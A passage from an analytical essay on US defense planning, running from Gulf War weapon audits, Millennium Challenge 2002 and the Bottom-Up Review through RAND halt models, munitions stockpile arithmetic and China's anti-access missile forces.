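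Biddle has the better case on the loss rate. Press's theory contains nothing that was new in 1991, so it does not easily explain a loss rate that no earlier army had achieved. But Press was asking why the war was one-sided, and that question may matter more to somebody deciding how many missiles to buy. Israel won in six days in 1967 with more than ten times the coalition's loss rate, so a quick victory does not require a loss rate as low as the coalition's.

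### How well the air weapons worked

GAO's auditors spent years checking the Pentagon's and manufacturers' claims about the air weapons against wartime records. The Pentagon had told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO estimated that a planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target. The upper figure is 80 percent of 75 percent, because the aircraft released its bombs on only about 75 percent of scheduled missions. Also excluding the third of reported hits that lacked support or conflicted with other records gives roughly the lower figure.

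The Pentagon reported a 98 percent success rate for the Tomahawk, but it counted every missile that launched properly as a success, whether or not it hit its target. Texas Instruments advertised its laser-guided bomb with the phrase "one target, one bomb", but in GAO's sample of 20 targets, aircraft dropped at least two of the bombs on each target and an average of four.

A planner who believed the slogan of one bomb per target would buy 1,000 bombs for 1,000 targets and, at four bombs per target, run out after destroying 250. Some of the extra bombs made up for misses, but others went to targets that aircraft may already have destroyed. Intelligence officers assessed the damage to only 41 percent of the strategic targets GAO studied, so commanders often sent aircraft back to be safe. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided weapons and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it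 destroyed.

Conditions were favorable. The land was flat and bare, Iraq hardly used electronic jamming, and its air force mostly hid or fled to Iran. Even so, clouds, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with the sensors, and pilots flying high to avoid ground fire sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck. GAO warned that such limits would matter most in a short war, which might leave no time to return to missed targets.

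The price of guided weapons also limited their use. Commanders told some pilots to save them for tanks, artillery and other valuable targets. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, approved no Tomahawk strikes after February 1, either because television pictures of daytime strikes on Baghdad had alarmed officials in Washington or because the missiles seemed too expensive for their small warheads.

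*GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the 1996 summary of the same study, objecting that it made stealth aircraft and guided bombs look no better than older, cheaper systems. The complaint is partly justified. GAO found no clear link between a weapon's cost and its performance, but several kinds of aircraft had often bombed the same target before anybody checked the damage, so the records could easily have failed to show a link. GAO disproved the manufacturers' slogans, but it accepted that small targets such as bunkers took far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones.

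Aircraft could hit much of what they could find, but the most serious failures came from not finding important targets. American intelligence had identified less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities before the end of the air campaign. The long hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

By 2002 the Pentagon was testing a concept called "rapid decisive operations", which depended on nearly complete information about the enemy. Analysts would first map the enemy in detail as a set of connected systems, including its politics, economy and armed forces. Commanders would then identify the parts that held the rest together and attack them quickly from several directions, using diplomacy and propaganda as well as bombs. If this worked, the enemy would lose the ability or the will to fight before the Americans had to destroy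 most of its army.

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise meant to assess this concept. It involved more than 13,500 people and combined live forces with computer simulations. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted Blue, the American side, against Red, a country on the Persian Gulf where a renegade general commanded the southern forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the renegade general.

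Van Riper's account of the exercise remained secret until 2024. The National Security Archive (2024), the research group that had requested the account, describes how Red used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat a simulated Navy battle group in ten minutes. According to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, the fleet had 16 ships, and missiles from patrol boats and converted civilian craft overwhelmed its Aegis defense system.

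Red struck first because its general thought war was coming anyway. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that Blue had issued an ultimatum with a deadline, had refused to negotiate, and was moving a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf. Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and directed aircraft with flashing lights from control towers, so Blue had few radio messages to intercept.

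The controllers then reduced the damage, ruling that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, because Blue needed the rest to continue. A retired naval officer who judged the attack from the simulation's results had counted far more. A software problem, discovered later, had kept some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles, one ship was saved, the cruiser *Antietam*.

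Blue got other help in this exercise about winning quickly. For most of it, Red was not allowed to start major attacks at night. Blue's ships also fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's chief of staff. A live airborne landing had to go ahead on schedule, so controllers told Red's air-defense units to switch on their radars, absorb Blue's attacks, and then turn off any radars that survived. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.

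General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise that September in a briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said that Red had been free to think, but within limits. The experiment had many concepts to test, and real troops were waiting to take part. Some of their ships and aircraft were available only briefly because of operations elsewhere, including Afghanistan. Operators could restore a sunken ship in the simulation within seconds, but they could not keep thousands of soldiers waiting while Blue recovered from its first defeat. Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also thought the $250 million had been "well spent".

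Kernan's defense justifies restarting the exercise but not treating what followed as a test, because fighting a scripted enemy cannot show whether a plan works. To his credit, Kernan did not declare the whole concept a success. Of the four main ideas, he was prepared to recommend two, a permanent headquarters staff and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He held back the two that rapid decisive operations most depended on, the detailed picture of the enemy and the method for predicting how attacks would affect it, because neither was ready.

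Red got one try in a simulation that Van Riper himself criticized for its errors, so the exercise doesn't prove that small boats would sink a real American fleet. Still, Van Riper judged Blue's attack neither rapid nor decisive. Blue had needed 23 days to bring in its remaining forces and begin its offensive, and at the end Red still held the southern mainland.

### The assumption of near-complete knowledge

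McMaster, by then a lieutenant colonel, finished *Crack in the Foundation* in April 2003, with Biddle as adviser. It argues that the Pentagon's plans for reform, which it called "transformation", rested on a belief that sensors, computers and networks would make war almost predictable. Planners used the term "dominant battlespace knowledge" to mean knowing everything relevant to a decision and being able to predict with great confidence what the enemy would soon do.

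McMaster found a contradiction in *Joint Operations Concepts*, the Pentagon's paper on how its forces would fight. The paper described the world as "dynamic, uncertain, and complex" and predicted that enemies would adapt and hide. But it assumed that American forces would gain better information than their enemies, without explaining how they would overcome these obstacles.

Better sensors can reduce uncertainty, and McMaster praised the equipment that let commanders see their own units and recent imagery. But commanders also need to know things that no sensor can detect. McMaster drew on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who wrote that nobody can tell beforehand whether the first shock of battle will break an enemy or stiffen its resistance. In 1991, a map of every Iraqi tank would not have shown that the conscripts would surrender and the Republican Guard would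 fight.

Earlier, in Millennium Challenge, Blue attacked Red's communications, expecting Red to switch to cell phones and satellites, which Blue could intercept. Red used couriers instead. According to Van Riper, Blue's database contained information about this method, but Blue kept relying on its usual technical measures. Collecting more data would not have helped, because Blue did not act on what it already had.

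McMaster may have been attacking the strongest version of the idea. An army can benefit from knowing more than its enemy even if it doesn't know everything, and officers who worked on *Joint Operations Concepts* had removed some of its most extreme claims. Such edits did not impress McMaster. In similar papers, they had changed "perfect" intelligence to "near-perfect" but left the plans much the same.

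The assumption also affects how many weapons a country needs. A force that knows which 50 targets will make an enemy collapse can prepare for a short war with a small stockpile. A force that doesn't know them must attack many more targets, assess the results, and have enough weapons left to try again.

### Baghdad in three weeks

American and British forces invaded Iraq on March 20, 2003, with far fewer ground troops than the coalition had used in 1991, and Baghdad fell on April 9. About two thirds of the bombs and missiles their aircraft used were guided. Many were JDAMs, which steer by satellite signals and so could hit fixed targets through the clouds and dust that had hampered laser-guided bombs in 1991.

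President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations on May 1, 2003, when about 140 American service members had died. American forces had taken Baghdad quickly, but they fought insurgents and militias for years afterward and did not leave until December 2011. By then about 4,500 had died, roughly 97 percent of them after the president's announcement.

The 1991 war lasted 43 days, but it left Saddam Hussein in power, and American aircraft patrolled parts of Iraq until the next invasion. McMaster thinks that confusion about the battlefield situation contributed to the decision to stop the ground war after 100 hours, which let much of the Republican Guard escape and crush uprisings. An essay in War on the Rocks praises the United States for this restraint. The occupation after 2003 makes the decision look wiser, since going on to Baghdad in 1991 might only have started an occupation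 earlier.

One can read the 2003 war as a technological success that politicians then wasted. A small, fast, well-informed force destroyed a regular army and government in three weeks, as the advocates of transformation had promised. In May, the American occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their pay, and some joined the insurgency. On this view, the weapons did what the Pentagon had bought them to do, and the United States failed because it had no workable plan for governing Iraq.

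This account of the invasion is mostly right, but it applies less well to other regular armies, because Iraq's had been badly led in 1991 and had since been under sanctions for 12 years. Biddle's argument implies that the United States would easily defeat such an army.

The politics and the military planning are also hard to separate. In February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders rejected the estimate. They had favored a smaller invasion force partly because they believed speed and information could replace numbers. This approach worked against Iraqi tank divisions, but the same troops then had to guard ministries, borders and ammunition dumps, where a faster network was little use. We can't know whether a larger force would have prevented the insurgency,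 particularly if the Iraqi army and the Baath Party had still been dissolved.

McMaster later blamed the 1991 victory for some of this overconfidence. He argued that Americans had ignored how inept and unmotivated the Iraqis were, and had expected technology to bring the dominance on land that it had brought at sea and in the air, History News Network reports. But soldiers on land fight among civilians. After six years of fighting, he complained that the Army had still not significantly revised the brigades it had designed to "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively", according to Defense Industry Daily.

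The occupation did little to make planners rethink their missile stocks. Insurgents who planted roadside bombs and hid in cities offered few targets for Tomahawk missiles, and they had no air force for Patriots to shoot down. An officer could spend years fighting them and still believe that the next war against a regular army would end before the missiles ran out. The Army was short of soldiers instead, and in 2007 it lengthened their tours in Iraq from 12 months to 15.

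## Planning for two regional wars after 1993

A decade before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon had already decided to size its forces for quick victories over countries like Iraq. Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, began a review of the armed forces in March 1993 because the Soviet threat that had determined their size was gone. In *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, Aspin (1993) concluded that the United States should be able to win two major regional wars that broke out at nearly the same time.

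### The Bottom-Up Review

Aspin argued that a war in one region might tempt an enemy in another to attack, and that a force big enough for two ordinary enemies might also cope with a single, unexpectedly strong one. The two main wars planned for in the 1960s were much larger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States then planned for "two and a half" wars, including a Soviet invasion of Europe and a Chinese attack in Asia. Aspin's planners worked mainly with two scenarios, one in which a rearmed Iraq invaded Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and another in which North Korea invaded the South. In both, the enemy attacked with large numbers of tanks and little warning, while most American forces were still at home.

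Aspin expected each war to have four phases. First, American aircraft and missiles would help the ally under attack halt the invasion. More forces would then arrive while bombing wore the enemy down. A large counteroffensive would follow, and a smaller force would stay behind to keep the peace. The halt had the highest priority because an invader who captured a port or an oil field could bargain with it, and the Americans would have to retake any lost territory.

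For one regional war, Aspin allowed four or five Army divisions, four or five Marine brigades, ten wings of fighters, 100 heavy bombers, and four or five aircraft carriers. Two wars would need about twice as much, except that scarce aircraft such as the B-2 and the F-117 would probably have to move from one war to the other. The plan for the second war therefore depended on the first going well enough to release those aircraft in time. The analysts did consider how long the fighting might last, but Aspin did not specify a number of days for any of the four phases. This partly supports Brose's complaint that the two-war goal left out duration.

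The previous administration had set more specific goals. *Rand's New Calculus and the Impasse of US Defense Restructuring*, a critique of a RAND Corporation study, reports that the 1992 planning guidance called for winning a war in the Persian Gulf region within 100 days of the decision to send troops, a war in Korea within five months, and two overlapping wars within eight. In 1990 and 1991, the United States had taken nearly seven months to send its forces to the Gulf and defeat Iraq, so the Gulf goal was to win about twice as fast.

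The critique argues that this speed was a choice, because the United States could hold a defensive line first and attack months later, as it had in 1991. That would leave time to call up reserves and allow a smaller full-time force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had drafted a similar plan, "win-hold-win", in which American forces would hold one enemy while defeating the other. In May 1993 the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that this plan was emerging as the favorite, but Aspin chose the more demanding standard.

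Waiting would have been easier in Saudi Arabia, which has a lot of empty desert, than in South Korea, whose capital is about 50 kilometers from the border. In the Los Angeles Times article *Scenarios for a 2nd Korean War Grim for U.S., South*, someone who had played North Korea in war games said one plan was to "take Seoul quickly and sue for peace". Senior officers were confident of winning such a war, but the expected casualties were enormous.

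### How long it takes to halt an invasion

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, built a series of simple models to estimate whether American forces could stop an invasion in time. Davis and Carrillo, in *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"* (1997), ran a spreadsheet through tens of thousands of combinations of circumstances. In its simplest form, the calculation is a division:

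$$\text{days to halt}=\frac{V}{A\times s\times k}$$

Here $V$ is the number of vehicles the defender must destroy to make the invader stop, $A$ is the number of attacking aircraft, $s$ is the number of sorties (flights) each aircraft makes per day, and $k$ is the number of vehicles an aircraft destroys per sortie. *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 1999) uses two sorties a day and three vehicles per sortie as an illustration, or six vehicles per aircraft per day.

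Suppose an invader will stop after losing 3,000 vehicles, and the defender has 100 aircraft that each destroy six vehicles a day. Together they destroy 600 vehicles a day and halt the invasion in five days. If the invader advances 50 kilometers a day, it gets 250 kilometers past the border and does not reach an oil field 300 kilometers from the border.

If the invader's air defenses keep the aircraft away for a week, the halt comes after 12 days instead of five, and by then the invader could have driven 600 kilometers. It reaches the oil field on the sixth day, before the first aircraft has attacked. Although its weapons are as good as before, the defender now needs a counteroffensive that could take months to prepare to recover the oil field.

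The week's delay does not change the number of antitank weapons needed for the halt. If each sortie destroys three vehicles and each aircraft carries four weapons, destroying 3,000 vehicles takes 1,000 sorties and 4,000 weapons. Less effective weapons would lengthen the war and raise this number. If each sortie destroys only half a vehicle on average, the halt takes 30 days and 24,000 weapons. Misjudging access to the battlefield therefore mostly affects a planner's estimate of time, while misjudging accuracy also leads the planner to buy the wrong number of weapons.

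Estimates of $k$ varied by much more than this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Halt an Invasion* describes a dispute over Tacwar, a computer model that the Pentagon used to compare forces. In Tacwar, destroying one armored personnel carrier originally took 16 sorties. Its users later changed this to three or four, which the Air Force still thought was too pessimistic. The invented invasion above would take 240 days to halt with Tacwar's original figure, 45 to 60 with the revised one, and five with RAND's illustrative figure. Planners therefore expected a short war partly because of what they assumed about their own weapons.

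### RAND's detailed version

RAND analysts David Ochmanek, Edward Harshberger, David Thaler and Glenn Kent set out a more careful model in *Find, Hit, Win*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It assumed that aircraft could not attack freely at first, because most would spend the first four or five days destroying air defenses and protecting bases. The invader had 9,600 armored vehicles and advanced 70 kilometers a day along each of two roads, toward an objective 350 kilometers from the border. A unit stopped once it had lost about 70 percent of its armored vehicles.

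The model measures the invader's columns in kilometers of road as well as in vehicles. Fifty B-1B bombers fly a total of 37 sorties a day, and 25 of those find a column of armor. On each of those 25, the bomber drops 30 canisters, each scattering 40 small heat-seeking warheads. The analysts allow ten canisters per kilometer of column, so the bombers can stop 75 kilometers a day, over half of the 140 kilometers that the invader can send down the two roads. Other aircraft, helicopters and missiles have to stop the rest.

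By the seventh day the defenders could stop more than 140 kilometers of column a day, and by the tenth they had attacked every column. The analysts then changed some of the conditions:

| Conditions | Farthest advance of the invader |
|---|---|
| Base case | 260 km |
| Seven slower routes instead of two | 240 km |
| Seven routes, with vehicles twice as far apart | About 240 km |
| Chemical or similar weapons halve most land-based sortie rates | 340 km |
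| No aircraft from carriers | Almost 350 km |
| Naval forces only | Reaches the objective by the ninth day |

The invader reached the objective only in the last case, but it sometimes came close in the others. Even in the base case it stopped 90 kilometers short, less than a day and a half's advance. If fighting the air defenses had taken two more days, the invader could well have got through.

Ochmanek and his colleagues had tried to be cautious. They assumed that each sortie would destroy almost 90 percent fewer vehicles than the weapons had destroyed in tests. They also limited their conclusion to places with little forest and few towns, but the model still depended on the invader staying on the road.

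An army that hides for most of the day is much harder to halt. Davis and colleagues pointed out that vehicles can drive 30 kilometers in an hour but need to cover only about 60 in a day. If they spend the other 22 hours under trees or camouflage, aircraft that arrive on a fixed schedule will mostly find empty roads. The defender could keep aircraft circling nearby, but they would fly fewer sorties. It was unclear whether second-rate armies could manage to hide and move in short bursts like this.

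The same three analysts, Davis, Bigelow and McEver, later investigated why a missile that had done well in one set of simulations did badly in another, in *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation* (2000). In the first set, a dense column crossed open ground, and each missile killed about three vehicles. In the second, the vehicles were far apart among many trees, and each missile killed a fifth to a tenth as many. The analysts traced much of the difference to timing. The missile had to arrive while the vehicles were crossing a clearing, and a small error in predicting their speed could make it arrive over an empty road.

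Planners could also be too pessimistic. The critique of RAND's earlier air power study criticizes RAND for giving Iraq an invasion force about twice as large as the one that took Kuwait in 1990. Davis and colleagues warned that an enemy with poor morale might give up long before losing most of its tanks, as many Iraqi conscripts had. That would make $V$ much smaller and the war shorter.

Planners also considered the possibility of losing access. MERIP's *Iran and the Virtual Reality of US War Games* (1995) describes games in which Iran and Iraq shut down Saudi airfields, mined the sea approaches, and took much of the Arabian Peninsula within ten days, but the American side still won. A restricted report on the games said that the United States needed better transport, mine clearing and missile defense but no other changes to the forces it was developing.

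The RAND model's most awkward result was that the planned stockpile of antitank canisters was too small to halt even one invasion in the base case. The halt used nearly 11,000 canisters, and the services planned to own fewer than 9,500. When the vehicles were spread farther apart, it took 17,000. These figures covered only the first phase of one war, and the strategy called for two.

The analysts wanted to spend another $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year on such munitions and the supporting sensors and networks, and to pay for this by cutting the forces that would arrive later. So some of the strongest believers in a quick victory through technology also wanted more munitions. The expectation of a short war does not explain why the stock was too small even for one.

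### From scenarios to missile orders

The Pentagon calculated its munitions needs through a separate process, which it standardized in 1994 and set down in a 1997 instruction. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2001) describes the steps. The planning guidance supplied the war scenarios. The Defense Intelligence Agency then estimated the enemy forces and installations the Americans would face, and regional commanders divided the targets among the services. Each service used computer simulations to work out which munitions, and how many, it would need to destroy its share.

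The services added munitions for training, for forces outside the two wars, and for whatever might happen after the wars ended. The sum was the total munitions requirement. The services compared it with what they already had and what they could afford before deciding what to buy.

Suppose the Navy's share is 1,000 targets and each takes two cruise missiles, for a total of 2,000. If the enemy is likely to repair a quarter of the targets, the Navy needs 500 more missiles to hit them again. It adds 500 for training and other purposes, which brings the requirement to 3,000. If it already owns 2,000 and has money for only 200 more, it buys those and remains 800 short.

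The length of the war affects this calculation only slightly, mainly through the list of targets and the estimate of how many the enemy will repair. A longer war gives the enemy time to repair more targets, build new ones and learn to hide them. A planner who works from a fixed list in effect assumes that the war will end soon after the attackers hit the last target on it.

In 2001 the auditors were more worried about buying too many munitions than too few. Since 1994, they and the Pentagon's inspector general had published 20 reports on how the services set munitions requirements. The reports found that bad data and inconsistent methods had inflated the requirements for some munitions. The services had used repair rates for Cold War enemies, which could fix damage faster than Iraq or North Korea. Sometimes more than one service planned to destroy the same targets, and each requested the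 weapons to do it.

Dividing up the targets was contentious because the split also affected how much each service could ask for. In 1999 the Pentagon tried having the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide them instead of the regional commander in the Middle East. The new method gave the Air Force many more targets and the Army fewer. The Army objected that counting targets made little sense on land, where an army can win by surrounding its enemy and cutting off supplies. The Navy and the regional command also objected, and the Pentagon suspended the results in July 2000.

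GAO's *Defense Management* (2002), the next year's audit, found that the Pentagon had corrected most of the faulty data, but that the munitions requirement still had too little connection with what the regional commanders thought they needed. The services planned about six years ahead, while the commanders were mostly concerned with the next two. The commanders also used their own simulations and scenarios, and preferred certain munitions. Some calculated their needs for 30 days of war and some for 180. They could therefore report a shortage of a weapon even when a service had met its own requirement.

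In one case all the regional commanders preferred the same munition, but they and the services disagreed about how many more were needed. The Pentagon agreed to buy as many as it could pay for and the manufacturer could make. That was a sensible response to an urgent shortage, but it did not settle how many were needed.

The Pentagon rewrote its instruction in October 2003 to make the services coordinate with the commanders. GAO's *Defense Management* (2005) found that the link was still inadequate and recommended stronger oversight. GAO marked those recommendations as implemented only after the Pentagon rewrote the instruction again in September 2009. In 2026, GAO still found a weak connection between requirements and purchases. Congress has tried to make the gap visible by requiring, in the U.S. Code, that each service chief report the total requirement, calculated without regard to budget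 limits, alongside the expected inventory.

### How long a stock lasts

Planners can also start from the stockpile and ask how long it would last. If a force begins with $S$ missiles, fires $u$ a day and receives $p$ a day from the factory, then

$$\text{days until empty}=\frac{S}{u-p}$$

This works only if the force uses missiles faster than the factory makes them. Otherwise the stock never runs out.

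A force that has 3,000 missiles, fires 50 a day and receives two a day loses 48 a day from its stock, so it would run out in about 62 days. Doubling the factory's output to four a day would add less than three days. Doubling the original stock would make the missiles last 125 days, and halving the rate of fire would make them last 130. Factory output therefore hardly matters in a two-month war, and an official who expects such a war has little reason to pay for a bigger factory.

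The factory matters much more in a war of 18 months, or about 548 days. To fire 50 missiles a day throughout, the force would need either a starting stock of about 26,300 or a factory that made about 44 a day from the beginning. A mix of the two would be more realistic, but a factory cannot go from two a day to 44 when the war starts, because adding production lines and training workers takes time. The value of $p$ in the first year of a war therefore depends mostly on decisions made years earlier.

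Under the two-war standard, the missiles would run out sooner. If a second war begins on the same day and also uses 50 missiles a day, the original stock lasts 31 days instead of 62. A commander would probably ration the missiles or switch to cheaper weapons well before then, so the formula is better for estimating when rationing must begin than for predicting when the stock will run out.

### The Last Supper and the budget

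The industry that made the missiles was shrinking at the same time. In 1993 William Perry, Aspin's deputy, called the heads of the big defense companies to a meeting that became known as "the Last Supper". Perry, who had promoted guided weapons in the 1970s, told them that the Pentagon could no longer support so many firms and that they should merge or find other business. According to CSIS, the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon on major weapons, fell from 51 to five.

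Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defense businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments, both of which made guided weapons.

In peacetime this saved money. For example, two factories might each be able to make 1,000 missiles a year and cost $100 million a year to keep open, while the Pentagon orders only 600 missiles a year in total. If the owners merge and close one factory, they save $100 million a year and can still fill every order, but the most they can make in an emergency falls from 2,000 missiles a year to 1,000. If they then sell the machines they are not using, it falls closer to 600.

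The mergers may get more blame for this than they deserve. A single company can maintain an idle production line if somebody pays for it, and 51 companies without orders would have closed lines anyway. Some would probably have gone bankrupt. But the mergers did leave the Pentagon with fewer alternative suppliers when one manufacturer fell behind.

Small orders made the problem worse because companies sized their factories to fill them. The services also often favored more visible ships and aircraft over munitions when they divided up their budgets. Munitions are easy to cut a little at a time. If the Navy has to save $100 million, it can buy 50 fewer missiles at $2 million each, but it can't buy 95 percent of a destroyer. Fifty missiles may seem too few to matter, and the Navy can assume it will make up the difference next year, but if it makes the same cut for ten years, it will be 500 missiles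 short.

Ochmanek and his colleagues saw the same tendency in the late 1990s. The big programs they thought were needed to halt an invasion, such as the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport aircraft, already had substantial funding. The advanced munitions, sensors and communication links that would make those aircraft useful were more likely to be delayed because they attracted less attention.

### The case for small stocks

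In 1993 it was reasonable not to prepare for a long war against a great power, because the United States had no obvious great-power enemy. Aspin described relations with Russia as "friendly and cooperative" and thought the most important dangers facing the country might be economic. Money spent on munitions for a Soviet-sized war would have been unavailable for reducing the debt or for the operations American forces were carrying out, such as those in Somalia and Iraq.

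Munitions also age. If the Pentagon had bought 5,000 extra missiles in 1994 to prepare for a great-power war, and they had a service life of 20 years, they would have expired in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. The Pentagon would have paid to buy, store and dispose of them without firing any in such a war. Refurbishment can extend a missile's life, but it also costs money, and by then the Pentagon might have preferred a newer design.

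This is a good justification for the small stocks of the 1990s, but a weaker one for the limited factory capacity. Aspin wanted to "retain the means to rebuild a larger force structure" in case an authoritarian Russia became a threat again. That plan was sensible if the United States had years of warning and an industry that could expand. It had the warning, since eight years passed between Russia's seizure of Crimea and its full invasion of Ukraine, at least twice as long as munitions take to arrive after an order. But when the Pentagon tried to increase production in 2022, the industry had very little spare capacity.

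## China's preparations against American power projection

The regional-war plans of the 1990s worked only if American aircraft could begin attacking from nearby bases and carriers within days. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have spent the three decades since preparing to prevent that. They have built missiles, submarines, aircraft and sensors to keep an enemy out of a region or make it dangerous to operate there. American analysts call these anti-access forces.

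### Lessons from 1991, 1996 and 1999

Iraq's army in 1991 had Soviet and Chinese equipment much like the PLA's own, so Chinese officers could easily imagine losing as Iraq had. Iraq might have faced a much weaker coalition if it had attacked ports and airfields in the first weeks of the buildup. In 1993, new strategic guidelines required the PLA to prepare for "local wars", limited in area and aims, under high-technology conditions.

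In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims, partly to intimidate voters before the island's first direct presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carriers with their escorts. The PLA had few ways to find the ships and even fewer to sink them. Over the next few years it bought destroyers and submarines from Russia and developed a ballistic missile to hit ships at sea.

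The Kosovo war of 1999 alarmed Chinese officers but also gave them some encouragement. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until Serbian forces left Kosovo, and lost nobody to enemy fire. But the Serbs had saved most of their tanks with decoys, camouflage and frequent movement. The PLA began to train for "three attacks and three defenses": attacking stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters, and defending against precision strikes, jamming and reconnaissance. During the war American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but many in Beijing didn't believe it. Chinese leaders put more money into weapons aimed at particular American weaknesses.

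### Missiles against airfields and carriers

The United States has few large air bases near Taiwan. Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is roughly 700 kilometers away, and Guam is about 2,700. At 900 kilometers an hour, a fighter takes about an hour and a half to fly from Okinawa to Taiwan and back. The round trip from Guam takes about six hours, and the fighter needs tanker aircraft to refuel it on the way.

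RAND's formula for halting an invasion depended partly on how many aircraft the defender had and how often they flew. Missile attacks on air bases can reduce both. Suppose 100 fighters on Okinawa each fly twice a day, for a total of 200 flights. If missiles destroy 40 on the ground and the other 60 withdraw to Guam, where each can fly only once every two days, the total falls to 30 flights a day, even though the surviving fighters are as capable as before.

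Until 2019, a 1987 treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China never joined the treaty and built many such missiles. The ranges below come from the Department of Defense's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*. The numbers are Pentagon estimates from a Business Insider article, *New Pentagon maps show the reach of China's expanding missile force*.

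| Missiles | Range | Launchers | Missiles in stock | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range (DF-17, DF-21) | 1,500–2,000 km | 300 | 1,300 | Okinawa and much of Japan |
| Intermediate-range (DF-26) | 3,000–4,000 km | 300 | 550 | Guam |
| Conventional DF-27 | 5,000–8,000 km | No separate figure | No separate figure | Alaska |

The department now treats the DF-27 as in service. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s New China Report*, ranks this among the main revelations of the department's report because China can now hit part of the United States without using nuclear weapons. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, points out that the launcher numbers may include launchers still under construction.

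Interceptors can protect a base against only a limited number of missiles. A base that has 48 interceptors ready and fires two at each incoming missile can engage 24. If China fires 40 missiles, at least 16 will get through, and the launchers will be empty for the next attack unless the crews have had time to reload.

Ships are harder to hit than fixed bases because they move. A carrier can travel about 55 kilometers in an hour. If a satellite spots it and the missile arrives half an hour later, the carrier could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometers. After an hour, the circle is four times as large, about 9,500 square kilometers. The missile's own sensor can search only part of that area. China therefore needs a continuous chain of satellites, radars, command posts and launchers, and the United States can defend a carrier by jamming or breaking any link in it.

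China's kill chain, the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike, has improved a great deal. By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites able to watch the earth's surface or collect signals, along with land-based radars that can probably detect ships far beyond the horizon. The Department of Defense judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers). But in *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) think the PLA could have serious trouble finding, hitting and assessing targets it has not planned for in advance. Nobody has seen it hit a maneuvering warship in combat.

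Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, thinks China may have enough DF-26 missiles to fire at destroyers, landing ships and fuel tankers as well as carriers (Panella, 2024, *China has a lot more missiles*). Nuclear-powered carriers still depend on tankers to fuel their aircraft and escorts.

China could run short of missiles too. Repair crews can often fill the craters in a runway within hours, so an attacker has to keep striking it. If China fired 50 of its 1,850 medium- and intermediate-range missiles a day, they would last 37 days, not counting new production. It also has shorter-range missiles, cruise missiles and bombers, but few of those can reach Guam. So the medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which worry American planners the most, look best suited to a short war.

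### System destruction warfare

Chinese military textbooks describe modern war as a confrontation between "systems of systems". Each side's sensors, headquarters, weapons, networks and supplies form one operational system, and the side whose system stops working loses, even if many of its ships and aircraft survive. Jeffrey Engstrom, a RAND analyst who studied these texts for a 2018 report, translates their term for disabling the enemy's system as "system destruction warfare".

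Engstrom found that the PLA wants to cut the flow of information through the enemy's system and disable essential functions, such as command and reconnaissance. It also wants to destroy the physical sites that link those functions, such as headquarters and relay stations. This should slow the enemy's cycle of finding a target, deciding what to do, attacking and checking the result. More recent PLA writings call the core concept "multi-domain precision warfare". The Department of Defense describes it as using networks and artificial intelligence to find "weak points in the U.S. operational system" and then combining forces of every kind against them.

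The PLA has jammers and lasers that can interfere with satellites, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Chinese satellites have practiced maneuvering close to others, and in 2022 one used a robotic arm to tow a dead satellite out of the way. In a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers gained access to American infrastructure networks, which they could later use to disrupt the movement of troops and supplies.

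Attacks on satellite signals could undo much of the advantage of precision. The U.S. Air Force credits the JDAM with landing half its bombs within about 5 meters of the target when it has satellite signals, and within about 30 meters when it doesn't. If $c$ is that distance, the standard formula for the chance that a bomb lands within $R$ meters of the target is

$$P=1-0.5^{(R/c)^2}$$

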